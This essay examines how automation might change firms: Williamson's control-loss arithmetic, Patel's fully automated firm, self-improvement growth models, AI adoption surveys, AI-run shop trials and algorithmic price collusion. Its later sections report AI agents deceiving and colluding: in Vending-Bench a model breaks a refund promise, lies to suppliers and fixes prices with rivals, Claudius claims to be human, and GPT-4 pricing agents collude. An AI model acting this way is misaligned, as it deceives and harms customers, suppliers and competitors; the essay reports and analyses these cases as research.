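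van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, set out Williamson's arithmetic. Let α be the share of a superior's intentions that a subordinate actually carries out. In a firm with n levels there are n − 1 hand-offs, so the share that survives from top to bottom is α multiplied by itself n − 1 times. If α is 90 per cent and there are six hand-offs, then 0.9⁶ = 0.53, and only 53 per cent of what the top manager wanted happens at the bottom.

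If each manager supervises five people, a firm with six hand-offs has 15,625 workers on its lowest level. In Williamson's model they produce about as much as 8,300 workers would under perfect control. Adding another layer still raises output, but it lowers output per worker and adds managers to pay, so at some point another layer isn't worth adding.

Not everyone accepts this. In a model by Marris and Mueller, a firm can grow without limit and lose no efficiency, though van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn argue that the model rests on a mistake. They go further than Williamson and claim that every organisation eventually becomes impossible to control, even in a stable environment, because its leaders stop getting the information they need to find out what is wrong. Their computer simulation shows that such a breakdown is plausible under their assumptions, but it can't show that it happens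 in every real organisation.

Workplace evidence suggests that 90 per cent per layer is too low for some messages and too high for others. *Transmission control through organizational hierarchy* used 2,363 questionnaires from 215 departments to compare two kinds of control. Control over output, such as a sales target, passed through three levels of hierarchy with relatively little loss. Control over behaviour showed almost no consistency from one level to the next and seemed to depend on local conditions. This is worrying if it holds generally, because an instruction to sell 10 per cent more would reach the bottom of a company mostly intact, while an instruction to treat customers decently would be lost on the way.

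Automation can reduce the decay in two ways. The first is more accurate hand-offs. If software passes on 99 per cent of a message each time instead of 90, then 94 per cent survives six hand-offs. The second is removing most of the layers. If one system instructs every worker directly, there is only one hand-off, and 90 per cent of the message survives even at the lower rate. An automated firm could therefore control behaviour in detail, where firms made of people mostly have to rely on targets. Whether customers would be treated better depends on what the people in charge want.

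Rising costs of control may also help explain why profit per employee shrinks as the number of employees grows. A reader of *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, a LessWrong post, cited this finding by Luis Bettencourt and Geoffrey West, who used data on more than 23,000 public companies. Another reader replied that companies rule the world anyway. That is fair, because a company with ten times the staff and half the profit per employee still makes five times the profit.

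### Patel's fully automated firm

In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel describes how a company might work without most of these limits. The essay, which he developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, assumes AI systems that can do basically anything a human can do. Patel thinks people who expect such systems pay too much attention to how clever each one will be. He expects the greater change to come from their being digital, which lets a firm copy them and combine what they learn.

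Copying would change hiring first. Companies today spend a lot of time finding and training good people, and a good engineer can only do one job at a time. An automated firm could train one excellent engineer and then run a million copies, each with the same skill and knowledge of the company's code. It could afford to train the original far more thoroughly than any person is trained, because the cost would be spread over all the copies. It could also copy a team that works well together and give each copy a different project.

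Patel expects an even larger effect on management. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, can't oversee 200,000 employees himself, so he relies on about 30,000 middle managers and on reports that leave most things out. Patel imagines copies of an AI version of Pichai replacing all the middle managers. The copies would review every piece of code and handle every negotiation, and a central system called "mega-Sundar" would absorb what each copy learned. In Williamson's terms, there would be hardly any hand-offs, and very little would get lost in them. Patel suggests that Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing for mega-Sundar, since a single good decision could be worth billions.

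A firm like this has several of the traits that Yudkowsky said distinguish a superintelligent machine from a company. He wrote that such a machine could think faster than people, run perfectly cooperative copies of itself as it obtained more computing power, and put one large mind to work on a problem where a company has to hire people who then talk to each other. So his objection to comparing companies with superintelligence gets weaker as companies automate. But his imaginary machine would be motivated to kill everyone who stands in its way, and nothing in Patel's essay gives the automated firm a motive of that kind.

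Patel is only 25 per cent sure that his essay roughly describes how such firms will work, and there are good reasons for doubt. Running copies takes computing power, which costs money. If a firm splits a project's fixed budget between two copies, each can do only half as much thinking, and they use up some of that coordinating. A firm would run a million engineers only if the millionth earned more than it cost, and a firm with too few chips may be as short of talent as firms are now. The copies also share their weaknesses. If one of 30,000 human managers misjudges something, the others may notice, but a flaw in the AI Pichai would be present in every department at once.

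One of the two difficulties Patel himself raises comes from the writer Gwern Branwen, who argues that any internal planning system needs an outside measure of success, which for a company is profit and loss. A firm that did nearly everything internally would have fewer market prices to check its plans against, and could become very efficient at making things nobody wants. Patel therefore expects much larger firms, but he doesn't think it inevitable that one will take over the whole economy.

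His other difficulty is the agency problem. He claims that it vanishes inside the firm, since every copy works for the same bottom line. But he thinks it gets worse between the firm and its shareholders, because the AI managers would know everything about the business while the shareholders would still know almost nothing. His claim about the inside of the firm assumes that the original system has the right aims. If it doesn't, copying it removes the disagreements between managers that might have exposed the problem.

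One reader objected that replacing engineers also gets rid of customers. This is a real concern for the economy if every company does it, but it won't hold back any particular company, because a firm's own staff usually account for only a tiny part of its sales.

Another reader, an engineer at a company with 300,000 employees, couldn't believe that software would ever replace people in non-trivial jobs. This is an objection to the essay's premise, and trials in which AI systems run real businesses are better evidence about that premise than the essay itself.

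### Whether a firm can improve itself

The remaining limit Yudkowsky describes is that companies do little to make themselves smarter. They reorganise and write new rules, but this tends to slow them down with bureaucracy. Nearly all of a company's intelligence is in its employees' brains, which no company can redesign.

Luke Muehlhauser said that skull size limits the brains that make up an organisation, whereas an AI could fill a warehouse. Sebastian Benthall, a researcher at Berkeley, replied in *Intelligence explosion in organizations* that many organisations already have a warehouse of computers, and he counts those computers as part of the organisation. On that definition, companies already work on their own intelligence whenever they buy better computers, hire analysts or pay for AI research.

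Both were partly right about firms made of people, which could improve their computers but not their managers. Automation replaces the managers with software, so an automated firm could in principle improve every part of itself. But most firms rent their AI from a supplier and can't alter how it works, so they would still have to wait for the supplier to improve it. Automation therefore removes this limit mainly for companies that build their own AI.

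How far such a firm could go depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, studied this using a model from Bostrom's book:

dI/dt = O / R

Here, I is a system's intelligence and dI/dt is how fast it grows. O is optimisation power, the effort that goes into improving the system, and R is recalcitrance, Bostrom's term for the system's resistance to improvement. Some of the effort comes from outside researchers and some from the system itself, which contributes more as it gets smarter.

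Suppose a system has an intelligence of 100, in arbitrary units. Outside researchers contribute 1 unit of effort and the system contributes a tenth of its intelligence, so the total effort is 11. If resistance stays constant at 1, intelligence at first grows by 11 points a year. By the time it reaches 1,000, the effort is 101, so it grows by 101 points a year. Growth keeps speeding up as intelligence rises, and the result is exponential.

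Suppose that resistance also rises with intelligence, perhaps because the system makes the easy discoveries first. Let resistance equal 0.5 plus 0.005 times intelligence, which again gives 1 at the start. At an intelligence of 1,000, the effort is still 101 but resistance is 5.5, so growth is only about 18 points a year. At 10,000, growth is just under 20 points a year, and it never exceeds 20 however intelligent the system becomes, so growth has become linear.

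| Years | Intelligence with constant resistance | Intelligence with rising resistance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 289 | 230 |
| 20 | 803 | 385 |
| 50 | about 16,300 | about 910 |
| 100 | about 2.4 million | about 1,850 |

The two paths end far apart but look fairly similar for the first ten years. Someone measuring a real system's progress over that period, with the usual measurement error, might have trouble telling which path it was on. Linear growth can also be fast. The model doesn't fix the unit of time, and if each "year" in the table were a week, even the linear path would increase intelligence eighteenfold in under two years.

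### Data and hardware as the bottleneck

Benthall argued that resistance would rise, because any intelligent system has to make predictions and there are only a few ways to get better at that. In his model, a system starts with a prior (how likely it considers each hypothesis before it sees any evidence) and updates those probabilities as data comes in. It can make the calculation more accurate until it is perfect, and faster until it reaches the limit of its hardware. It can't improve its prior just by thinking, since the prior is by definition what it believed before it learned anything. The remaining option is to collect better data, which has no obvious limit but requires dealing with the outside world.

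He concluded that a system couldn't get very far by rewriting its own algorithms, and would need more hardware and more data. If those get harder to find as the system grows, an intelligence explosion becomes very unlikely. He therefore thought that people worried about AI should pay more attention to who controls computing hardware and data storage.

His critics in the LessWrong discussion of *Don't Fear the Reaper* found a serious gap in this argument. Even if improvement must stop somewhere, the limit could be so far above the human range that it would make no practical difference to us. Another critic pointed out that much of the skill in prediction lies in finding good approximations when data and memory are short, and better algorithms could help a great deal with that. If prediction only meant applying the formula, people would differ only in their speed and in what they had seen.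 To rule out an explosion, resistance would have to rise at least in proportion to intelligence over the range that matters, and Benthall gave little support for that. If resistance rose only with the square root of intelligence, growth would be slower than exponential but would still speed up.

These objections are right, and Benthall said his argument wasn't decisive. But even if he is wrong about how soon self-improvement runs out, hardware and data may still be scarce. If they are, the firms that already have them are best placed to improve, and those firms are mostly large. A company with many customers sees many problems and learns whether its solutions worked, and it can spend the profits on more chips. Patel makes a similar point about automated firms. General Motors could hire Tesla's engineers, or in the future he imagines, copy people with the same skills, but it still wouldn't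 have the millions of hours of driving data behind Tesla's self-driving software.

Some things reduce a large firm's advantage in data and computing power. Data from one business may be of little use in another, and a small firm can rent computing power by the hour. A critic of Benthall noted that a system with access to the internet would have far more data than it could process in any reasonable time, so owning data gives an advantage mainly when nobody else can get it. Benthall expected many systems to compete for data and computing power, with none in control. That is less alarming than a single superintelligence, but a world of large automated firms would look the same.

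In 2026, AI developers use their own systems to help with research on the next ones. In Benthall's model this adds to O, since the system now supplies more of the effort that goes into improving it. Whether R, the resistance to improvement, has changed depends on how much progress speeds up. If a company doubles its research effort by adding AI researchers, resistance has stayed constant if progress becomes twice as fast, and has doubled if progress continues at the old pace. When a company reports only how much of its research AI now does, we learn about the effort, but we can't estimate resistance without also knowing how much faster its systems are improving.

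AI systems can propose experiments and write the code for them very quickly, but each experiment still has to run on chips. If a laboratory has a thousand times as many ideas and the same number of chips, most of the ideas will have to wait. Better algorithms can shorten the wait by getting more out of each chip, and Benthall's critics thought he had underrated this kind of improvement. But a firm with more chips can test more of those algorithms, so software may also improve fastest at the firms that own the most hardware.

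## What automated business practices have done so far

No company yet works the way Patel imagines, with copies of one system doing all the management. Surveys give a rough idea of how far companies are from this, but most record only whether a firm uses AI, so a firm that drafts emails with a chatbot counts the same as one whose software sets every price.

### How many firms use AI, and for what

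The main official figures come from the United States. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17 and 20 per cent of American businesses surveyed from December 2025 to early May 2026 had used AI in the previous two weeks. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share was 37 per cent. Poets&Quants for Undergrads reports an analysis of the same survey that puts the overall share at 21.7 per cent in July. Older Census figures were much lower, partly because the question covered only AI used "in producing goods or services" until November 2025, when it was widened to any business function.

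Other surveys give far higher numbers:

| Source | Who answered | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Census Bureau | American businesses with employees | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 17–20% |
| NBER working paper | About 6,000 executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | Any AI technology | 69% |
| Goldman Sachs | 2,473 alumni of its small-business programme | Any AI use | 86% |
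| McKinsey | 1,719 respondents to its global survey | Regular use in at least one function | Nearly 90% |

Much of the spread comes from which firms respond and how the survey counts them. The Census headline figure gives a shop with three employees the same weight as a bank with 50,000. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), which used a more detailed version of the Census survey, reports that 18 per cent of firms used AI, or 32 per cent when firms are weighted by employment. Only about 10 per cent of the businesses contacted responded, so even the official figures could be too high if keen AI users were more likely to reply. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* reports 46.6 per cent, based on what businesses spend rather than what managers remember. However, the businesses in Ramp's data may be keener on software than most.

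The argument about automated firms depends more on what companies do with AI than on how many use it, and hardly any of the companies in the surveys below are automated firms. Bonney and colleagues found that 66 per cent of the firms using AI used it only to help people with tasks. Of the firms that had replaced some tasks with AI, 71 per cent had replaced only a small number. AI had led to job cuts at about 2 per cent of firms. A survey for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation, described in MHL News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI*, found that 6 per cent of small-business workers who use AI automate workflows with minimal human involvement. In the Goldman Sachs survey, reported in The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026), 18 per cent of the businesses using AI said they had fully integrated it into their core operations.

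Large companies are adopting AI agents faster than smaller ones. Agents are systems that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of McKinsey's August survey. Among respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion, 40 per cent said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22 per cent. But in any single function, such as IT or human resources, no more than about 12 per cent of all respondents said their organisation was scaling agents.

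In the same survey, however, 37 per cent of respondents attributed any operating profit to AI, about the same as the year before. The share reporting large gains, worth at least 5 per cent of operating profit, also stayed at about 6 per cent. All of these figures are self-reported, and McKinsey has little reason to play down the benefits of AI because it advises companies on adopting it.

About a third of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build its own with coding agents. This bears on Coase's question of why firms do some work themselves and buy the rest. In software, at least, AI seems to have lowered the cost of doing the work internally by more than it has lowered the cost of buying. We can't infer much about whole industries from this, since a firm can write its own scheduling tool and still buy everything else.

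AI developers report much deeper automation in their own work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May. In September it reported that Claude had "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic produced both figures itself and used its own models to rate who was leading the research.

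Outsiders can check only the code that developers publish. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined more than 2,000 public code repositories belonging to AI developers and other organisations with notable AI projects. By the end of the study period, 17 per cent of proposed changes carried traceable signs of AI authorship. This figure is a minimum because people can paste in AI-written code without leaving a trace. It therefore doesn't contradict Anthropic's figure.

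### Whether firms get more done

Software development is the best place to look for productivity gains, because firms adopted AI there early and programmers leave detailed records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before anyone merges it into the main version.

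The company reached its target in ten months. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of this increase came from AI, the study compared each developer's output before and after adopting the tools with that of colleagues whose AI use had not changed. Its main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. The typical pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61, which suggests that staff did not hit the target simply by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

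The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Developers chose when to start using AI, and the keenest may have changed their work habits in other ways at the same time. Two stricter methods, which estimate only the average effect of adoption, put it at about 14 and 18 per cent, and neither result is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. These methods may be too strict, because they attribute most of the rapid growth in early 2026 to the time period rather than to AI. The company also paid for unlimited AI use and had a lot of new code, where the gains were largest. In repositories created before 2022, the gain was about 12 per cent and could have been due to chance. The researchers therefore treat their results as an upper bound for the industry.

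*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and found that the productivity gains from AI coding tools shrink between writing code and releasing it. Developers who adopted every generation of these tools made 180 per cent more commits, which are small saved changes, and worked on 50 per cent more projects, but published only 30 per cent more releases. The number of new apps also rose in most of the four app marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not rise in any of them.

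Their explanation is that people have become the bottleneck. Someone still has to review the code and decide what to release, and AI-written code is a poor substitute for that effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which means that a great deal more of one makes up for very little of the other. A simplified version of their model, with a single stage and equal weights chosen for illustration, looks like this:

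Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Y is finished output, X is the supply of code and H is the human effort that turns code into a product. The exponent of −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25. Suppose all three start at 1. If AI raises X to 2.8, which matches the rise in commits, Y rises to only 1.24. However large X becomes, Y can't exceed 1.26. But if the firm doubles H while X is 2.8, Y rises to 2.27.

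The study can't measure software quality directly, and it leaves out programs that companies write for internal use, where much of the benefit may go. Low app use could also mean that customers need time to discover new apps.

Outside software, the measured effects are smaller still. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* summarises a survey of executives in four countries. According to @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), a Japanese report on the survey, 89 per cent of firms saw no effect of AI on productivity from 2023 to 2025, and more than 90 per cent saw none on employment. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 per cent over the following three years. Their answers predate most of the models of 2026, so they are better evidence of how slowly firms adapt than of what current systems could do.

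On this evidence, automation has made firms more capable, but by much less than the activity figures suggest. The capability premise is about the whole firm, not just its software, so support for it is still modest.

The bottleneck also gives firms a reason to remove people from the stages where they act as a check. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the volume of pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Humans approved about half of the pull requests without any comment. The share that received automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Some of the approvals without comment may have followed careful reading, but the pattern is roughly that of a manager approving decisions unread.

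Code quality did not obviously suffer. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, although that measure would miss security holes and other problems that take time to appear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found a similar but less clear pattern in public AI repositories. People reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no sign of AI, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about eight percentage points lower. That gap disappears when the analysis weights the figures by contributor. Among contributors the paper labels "fleet operators", the review rate was only about 50 per cent before the tools arrived and then fell below 30 per cent.

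### Businesses run by AI agents

A few experiments have put an AI system in charge of a very small business from the start, rather than slowly converting an existing firm. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, told the system that it owned the business, should make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claude could search the web, keep notes, message customers on Slack and change prices, while people restocked the shop.

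The shopkeeper, nicknamed Claudius, lost money. Anthropic reports that staff talked it into selling goods, including tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss, and that it claimed for a while to be a human in a blue blazer. It also passed up easy profits, such as when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost about $15 and it said only that it would keep the request in mind. A human shopkeeper this gullible would learn or go out of business within weeks, but the company running the experiment could keep funding Claudius.

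For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave Claudius better tools for tracking stock and customers, and added an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash. The Decoder reports that discounts fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways by half. The shop mostly made money. But Seymour Cash approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for each one it refused, and the two agents spent nights exchanging messages about eternal transcendence. An AI manager built on the same model as its subordinate is likely to share its weaknesses.

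It is hard to say what made the second shop better, because the new model, instructions, tools and roles all arrived together (IntuitionLabs, *Andon Labs' Project Vend*, 2026). The improvement was also fragile. In late 2025, journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* ran a version of the shop in their newsroom and persuaded it to give away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation it had bought for marketing, and it ended more than $1,000 in debt.

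Andon Labs also runs a simulated version. In the original Vending-Bench (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a vending machine. It has to find suppliers, order stock and set prices over a very long run. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of about $2,200, compared with about $840 for the one human who tried the task, though one person's single attempt is a weak benchmark for human shopkeepers. The model's runs also varied enormously. In one, it misread its situation, decided to close the business, and tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime.

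Later models made much more money but behaved worse. The second version of the test covers a simulated year, and the agent is instructed to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance. In February 2026 Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had finished with an average of about $8,000, compared with the previous best of about $5,500. It promised a customer a refund and then chose not to pay it. It also falsely told suppliers that it bought only from them, to get lower prices.

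In the multi-agent version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run competing vending machines in the same place and can email each other. Opus 4.6 persuaded its competitors to charge the same prices and noted approvingly that its coordination had worked. It also directed competitors to expensive suppliers and kept the good ones to itself.

These results show that an agent with an ordinary commercial goal can commit fraud and fix prices without anyone suggesting it. But telling the agent to do whatever it takes comes close to inviting such conduct, and few companies would put that instruction in writing. The model also appeared to know that it was in a simulation, so it may have acted more ruthlessly than it would in a real business, as people do in games. A better test would give the agent real customers and an ordinary instruction to make money within the law. Project Vend came closer to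 that, and its agent's main failing was being too generous.

### Prices that algorithms set

Algorithmic pricing is a better guide to harm from automation than vending machines are, because real firms have used it for years. It also shows how harm can arise unintentionally. Competition law mostly depends on finding an agreement between competitors, but software may raise prices without one.

Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello showed how in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). They simulated two firms selling similar products, each with a simple learning program that set its price every round. The program used a method called Q-learning, which keeps a table of how good each price seems in each situation. In the main experiment there were 15 possible prices, and a situation was just the pair of prices from the previous round, so the table covered 225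 situations. After each round the program updated one entry:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit this round + δ × best value available next round)

The learning rate α determines how much weight the program gives to its latest experience, and δ how much it gives to later profits. At first the program tried many prices at random, and over time it settled on those with the highest values, without being told that the other firm existed.

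In the study, the programs consistently learned to charge above the competitive price. The firms usually earned between 70 and 90 per cent of the extra profit that a monopoly would make compared with competition. For example, if they would earn 100 under competition and 150 as a perfect cartel, they would usually earn between 135 and 145 using the programs.

To find out what was keeping prices high, the experimenters forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its price in response, which made the deviation unprofitable, and both returned to the high price over the next few rounds. Human cartels punish cheats in the same way, but these programs learned to do it by trial and error, without ever communicating.

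The main objection is that learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds in a market that never changed. A real firm could not afford to set random prices for that long, although it might train the software in a simulation first. The program's design also matters. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that prices fell to competitive levels when programs could also learn from the profits that other prices would have earned. Abada and Lambin argued that seemingly collusive prices can come from programs that stop exploring too soon, without any strategy of punishing price cuts. The cause makes little difference to customers, but it matters to regulators because better software might fix the exploration problem.

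Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They had no list of which stations had bought it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in behaviour, such as a station starting to change its prices more often or respond to rivals more quickly. Stations that adopted the software earned higher margins, but only if they had competitors nearby. In an early version of the study, the average rise was about 9 per cent. Where two stations had a market to themselves, margins rose only if both adopted, and then by about 28 per cent.

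The comparison with isolated stations is the strongest part of this evidence. If the software had only been better at predicting demand, a station without competitors should have gained from it too. Margins also began to rise only about a year after both stations adopted the software, which fits the laboratory results and is what one would expect if the programs needed time to learn. But the inferred adoption dates could be wrong, and nobody outside the companies could see what the software was doing. Fast software can also keep prices up without learning to collude, because a station owner who expects a rival to match any price cut within minutes has nothing to gain from making one.

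The objection about slow learning doesn't apply to language models. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had GPT-4 set prices in a market much like Calvano's. Each agent saw past prices and profits and could write notes to use in later rounds. Within 300 rounds, pairs of agents settled on prices above the competitive level, though their instructions didn't mention collusion.

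Small differences in the wording of the agents' instructions affected how high prices went. Agents warned not to undermine profitability charged more than agents reminded that a lower price usually sells more. A manager could write either instruction without thinking about competition. The experiment was simple, however, and both sellers normally ran the same model. The pattern might not hold in a real market with new entrants and impatient customers.

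The best-known legal case concerns RealPage, an American company whose software recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department and eight states sued it in August 2024, alleging that competing landlords gave RealPage private data about their leases, which the software used to recommend rents to all of them. They also alleged that RealPage had about 80 per cent of the market for such software. RealPage replied that landlords were free to reject its recommendations and that the software sometimes recommended lower rents.

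In December 2024 the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that pricing algorithms cost tenants in buildings that used them an average of $70 a month. Calder-Wang and Kim estimated about $25 a month. They also found that landlords using such software lowered rents faster in bad times, so part of its effect was ordinary good management.

In November 2025 the Justice Department and RealPage proposed a settlement. The software may no longer use competitors' private data to set current rents, and RealPage may train its models only on private data that is at least a year old. The company also accepted a monitor, but paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing. In a separate class action, Greystar and more than twenty other landlords agreed to pay over $141 million in total. The news organisation ProPublica had first reported on the software about three years earlier, and tenants kept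 paying the recommended rents in the meantime.

RealPage is weaker evidence of harm without intent than the German petrol stations, because people at the company designed a product that pooled rivals' data, and landlords knew roughly what they were buying. The case does show that software can coordinate an industry through a shared supplier, so that a misjudgement or a bad incentive at one company affects rents in many cities at once. The settlement covers only the sharing of private data. If every landlord instead bought a separate program that tracked public rents and learned, as Calvano's programs did, that undercutting is unprofitable, tenants could pay just as much, and a prosecutor would struggle to find an agreement to challenge.

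## How large firms become entrenched

RealPage changed its software after about three years of effort by journalists, tenants and the Justice Department. Against an entrenched firm, such efforts fail or succeed too late to matter. Competitors can correct a firm by taking its customers, and owners can do so by replacing its managers or withdrawing their money. Courts can make it pay for harm, and governments can change the rules it works under. Size already weakens all of these checks to some degree. Automation could weaken them further, though in a few ways it would help the people trying to correct the firm.

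### Competitors

A large firm can spread fixed costs over more sales. Suppose that software able to run most of a business costs £1 billion to develop. A firm with sales of £100 billion pays 1p for each pound of sales, while a firm with sales of £5 billion pays 20p, which is more than most firms earn in profit. Staff give large firms less of this advantage, because a firm with twenty times the work needs roughly twenty times the people. A small firm can rent its software instead, but then some of the advantage passes to the supplier, which may be even larger.

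Large American firms are also automating sooner than small ones. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites newer Census figures showing that 42 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees were using AI by August 2026, almost twice the rate for all businesses. Small firms may just be adopting AI later, as they did with websites, but a few years' head start could matter if automated firms grow quickly.

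Size has not given AI developers a lasting lead. In 2022 OpenAI got ahead of Google, which had far more data, chips and money. The lead has since passed between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic several times, and open models, which anyone can download and run, have usually caught up with the best closed ones within about a year. A firm whose main advantage is better software should therefore expect to lose that advantage fairly soon. But the leaders are all very well funded, so these changes are weak evidence that a newcomer without billions to spend could displace any of them. A firm could also lose its lead in software and still keep its customers because it owns the warehouses or holds the licences.

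### A century of concentration

Large American firms as a group have long been growing relative to small ones, whatever happens to individual leaders. For *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (2024), Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann digitised tax statistics from 1918 to 2018 that sort companies by size. The largest 1 per cent of corporations held 70 per cent of all corporate assets in the early 1930s and 97 per cent by 2018. The share held by the largest 0.1 per cent rose from 47 to 88 per cent. The American Economic Association, which published the study, reports that the top 1 per cent's share of sales also rose, by 20 percentage points between 1959 and 2018.

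The longer record of concentration suggests that often-cited recent causes, such as weaker antitrust enforcement, can't fully explain the rise since the 1980s documented in earlier work by Autor and colleagues. In a draft of their study, Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2021) found that the timing and size of the increase in each industry closely matched how heavily it invested in research and information technology. This doesn't prove that technology caused the concentration, since large firms can also afford more research. But if it did, and AI has the same effect, AI will favour large firms too.

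These figures are weaker evidence of entrenchment than they look. Even the top 0.1 per cent contains thousands of companies, and studies of only the twenty or so largest firms tend to find weaker trends. Tax records for individual companies are confidential, so the study can't show whether the same firms stayed at the top. Many probably didn't, given Stross's figure of less than 20 years for the typical lifespan of a company in the S&P 500. (That figure needs care as well, because a company often leaves the index when a bigger one buys it, and then its assets are in even fewer hands.)

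Kwon and colleagues also say that they don't measure market power. Profits as a share of sales show no long-run trend over the century. Concentration can also rise nationally while it falls locally. If a national coffee chain opens across the road from a town's only café, the chain's share of the country's coffee sales goes up, but the town now has two places to buy coffee.

### Markups

Economists can measure market power more directly by looking at markups, or how far a firm's price exceeds its marginal cost (the cost of making one more unit). De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger (2020), in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, estimated that the average markup in the United States rose from 21 per cent in 1980 to 61 per cent in 2016. The median did not change. The average rose because the highest markups increased sharply and sales moved towards the firms that charged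 them.

Company accounts don't report marginal cost, so the study estimated markups with a formula:

price / marginal cost = θ × sales / cost of goods sold

The cost of goods sold is roughly what a firm spends directly on making its products. θ is the percentage by which output rises when the firm uses 1 per cent more of the inputs bought with that money. If θ is 0.85 and a firm has sales of £200 million and direct costs of £140 million, multiplying θ by sales and dividing by direct costs gives 1.21, a markup of 21 per cent.

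Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2025), in a comment with the same title as the article, found that the article's code left out 27 per cent of the usable observations without explanation. Most of the error came from dropping companies that don't report their selling and administrative costs separately, which at times included Ford and UPS. With the missing observations restored, the average markup still ended at a similar level, but nearly all of the rise came from finance and insurance. In that sector's data, interest received counts as sales, but interest paid usually isn't included in costs. By this method Fannie Mae, the mortgage company, had a markup of 2,130 per cent in 2016. Without finance and insurance, the average markup rose only from just under 30 per cent in the mid-1980s to about 35 per cent.

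The argument isn't over. The page for De Loecker and Eeckhout (2017), the working paper that became the article, mentions a reply to the critics and the critics' rejoinder. In *The Macroeconomics of Market Power*, a later review of the field, De Loecker and Eeckhout still hold that markups and profit rates have risen since 1980, both in the United States and around the world. But the accounting problem in finance looks real, and it makes the 61 per cent figure a poor basis for claims about firms in general.

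Both sides find that sales have moved towards firms with high markups. The critics find that individual firms' markups fell over time, and that the average rose slightly because customers moved to firms with higher markups. This fits a fairly benign explanation, which economists associate with Autor and colleagues, that the most efficient firms win customers and earn high markups because their costs are low. A firm that wins its position this way can still be hard to displace after it stops being the most efficient.

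Automation will make markups harder to interpret. When a firm replaces warehouse staff with software, its direct costs may fall while its development costs rise, and the ratio of sales to direct costs goes up. The estimate of θ should fall to compensate. But the study estimates θ for whole sectors over several years at a time, so one firm that automates early could appear to have gained market power when it has only changed how it spends money.

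Research by Gutierrez and Philippon, listed in a Brookings review (2019), links market concentration to lower capital investment. If concentration is the cause, firms with little competition may become complacent rather than grow explosively. Such a firm could resist correction for decades while hardly growing.

### How long it would take to outgrow an economy

Suppose that a firm produces 1 per cent of an economy's output and grows by 20 per cent a year, while everything else grows by 3 per cent. The firm's output starts at 1/99 of everyone else's, and this ratio rises each year by a factor of 1.20/1.03, or about 1.165. The firm has half the economy when the ratio reaches 1, which takes

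ln 99 / ln 1.165 ≈ 30 years.

If the firm grows by 40 per cent a year instead, it takes about 15 years.

| Years | Share of the economy at 20% growth | Share at 40% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 2% | 4% |
| 10 | 4% | 18% |
| 15 | 9% | 50% |
| 20 | 18% | 82% |
| 30 | 50% | 99% |

At 20 per cent growth, the firm still has less than a tenth of the economy halfway through the 30 years. A government that waited until the firm's share looked alarming would already have used most of its time to act.

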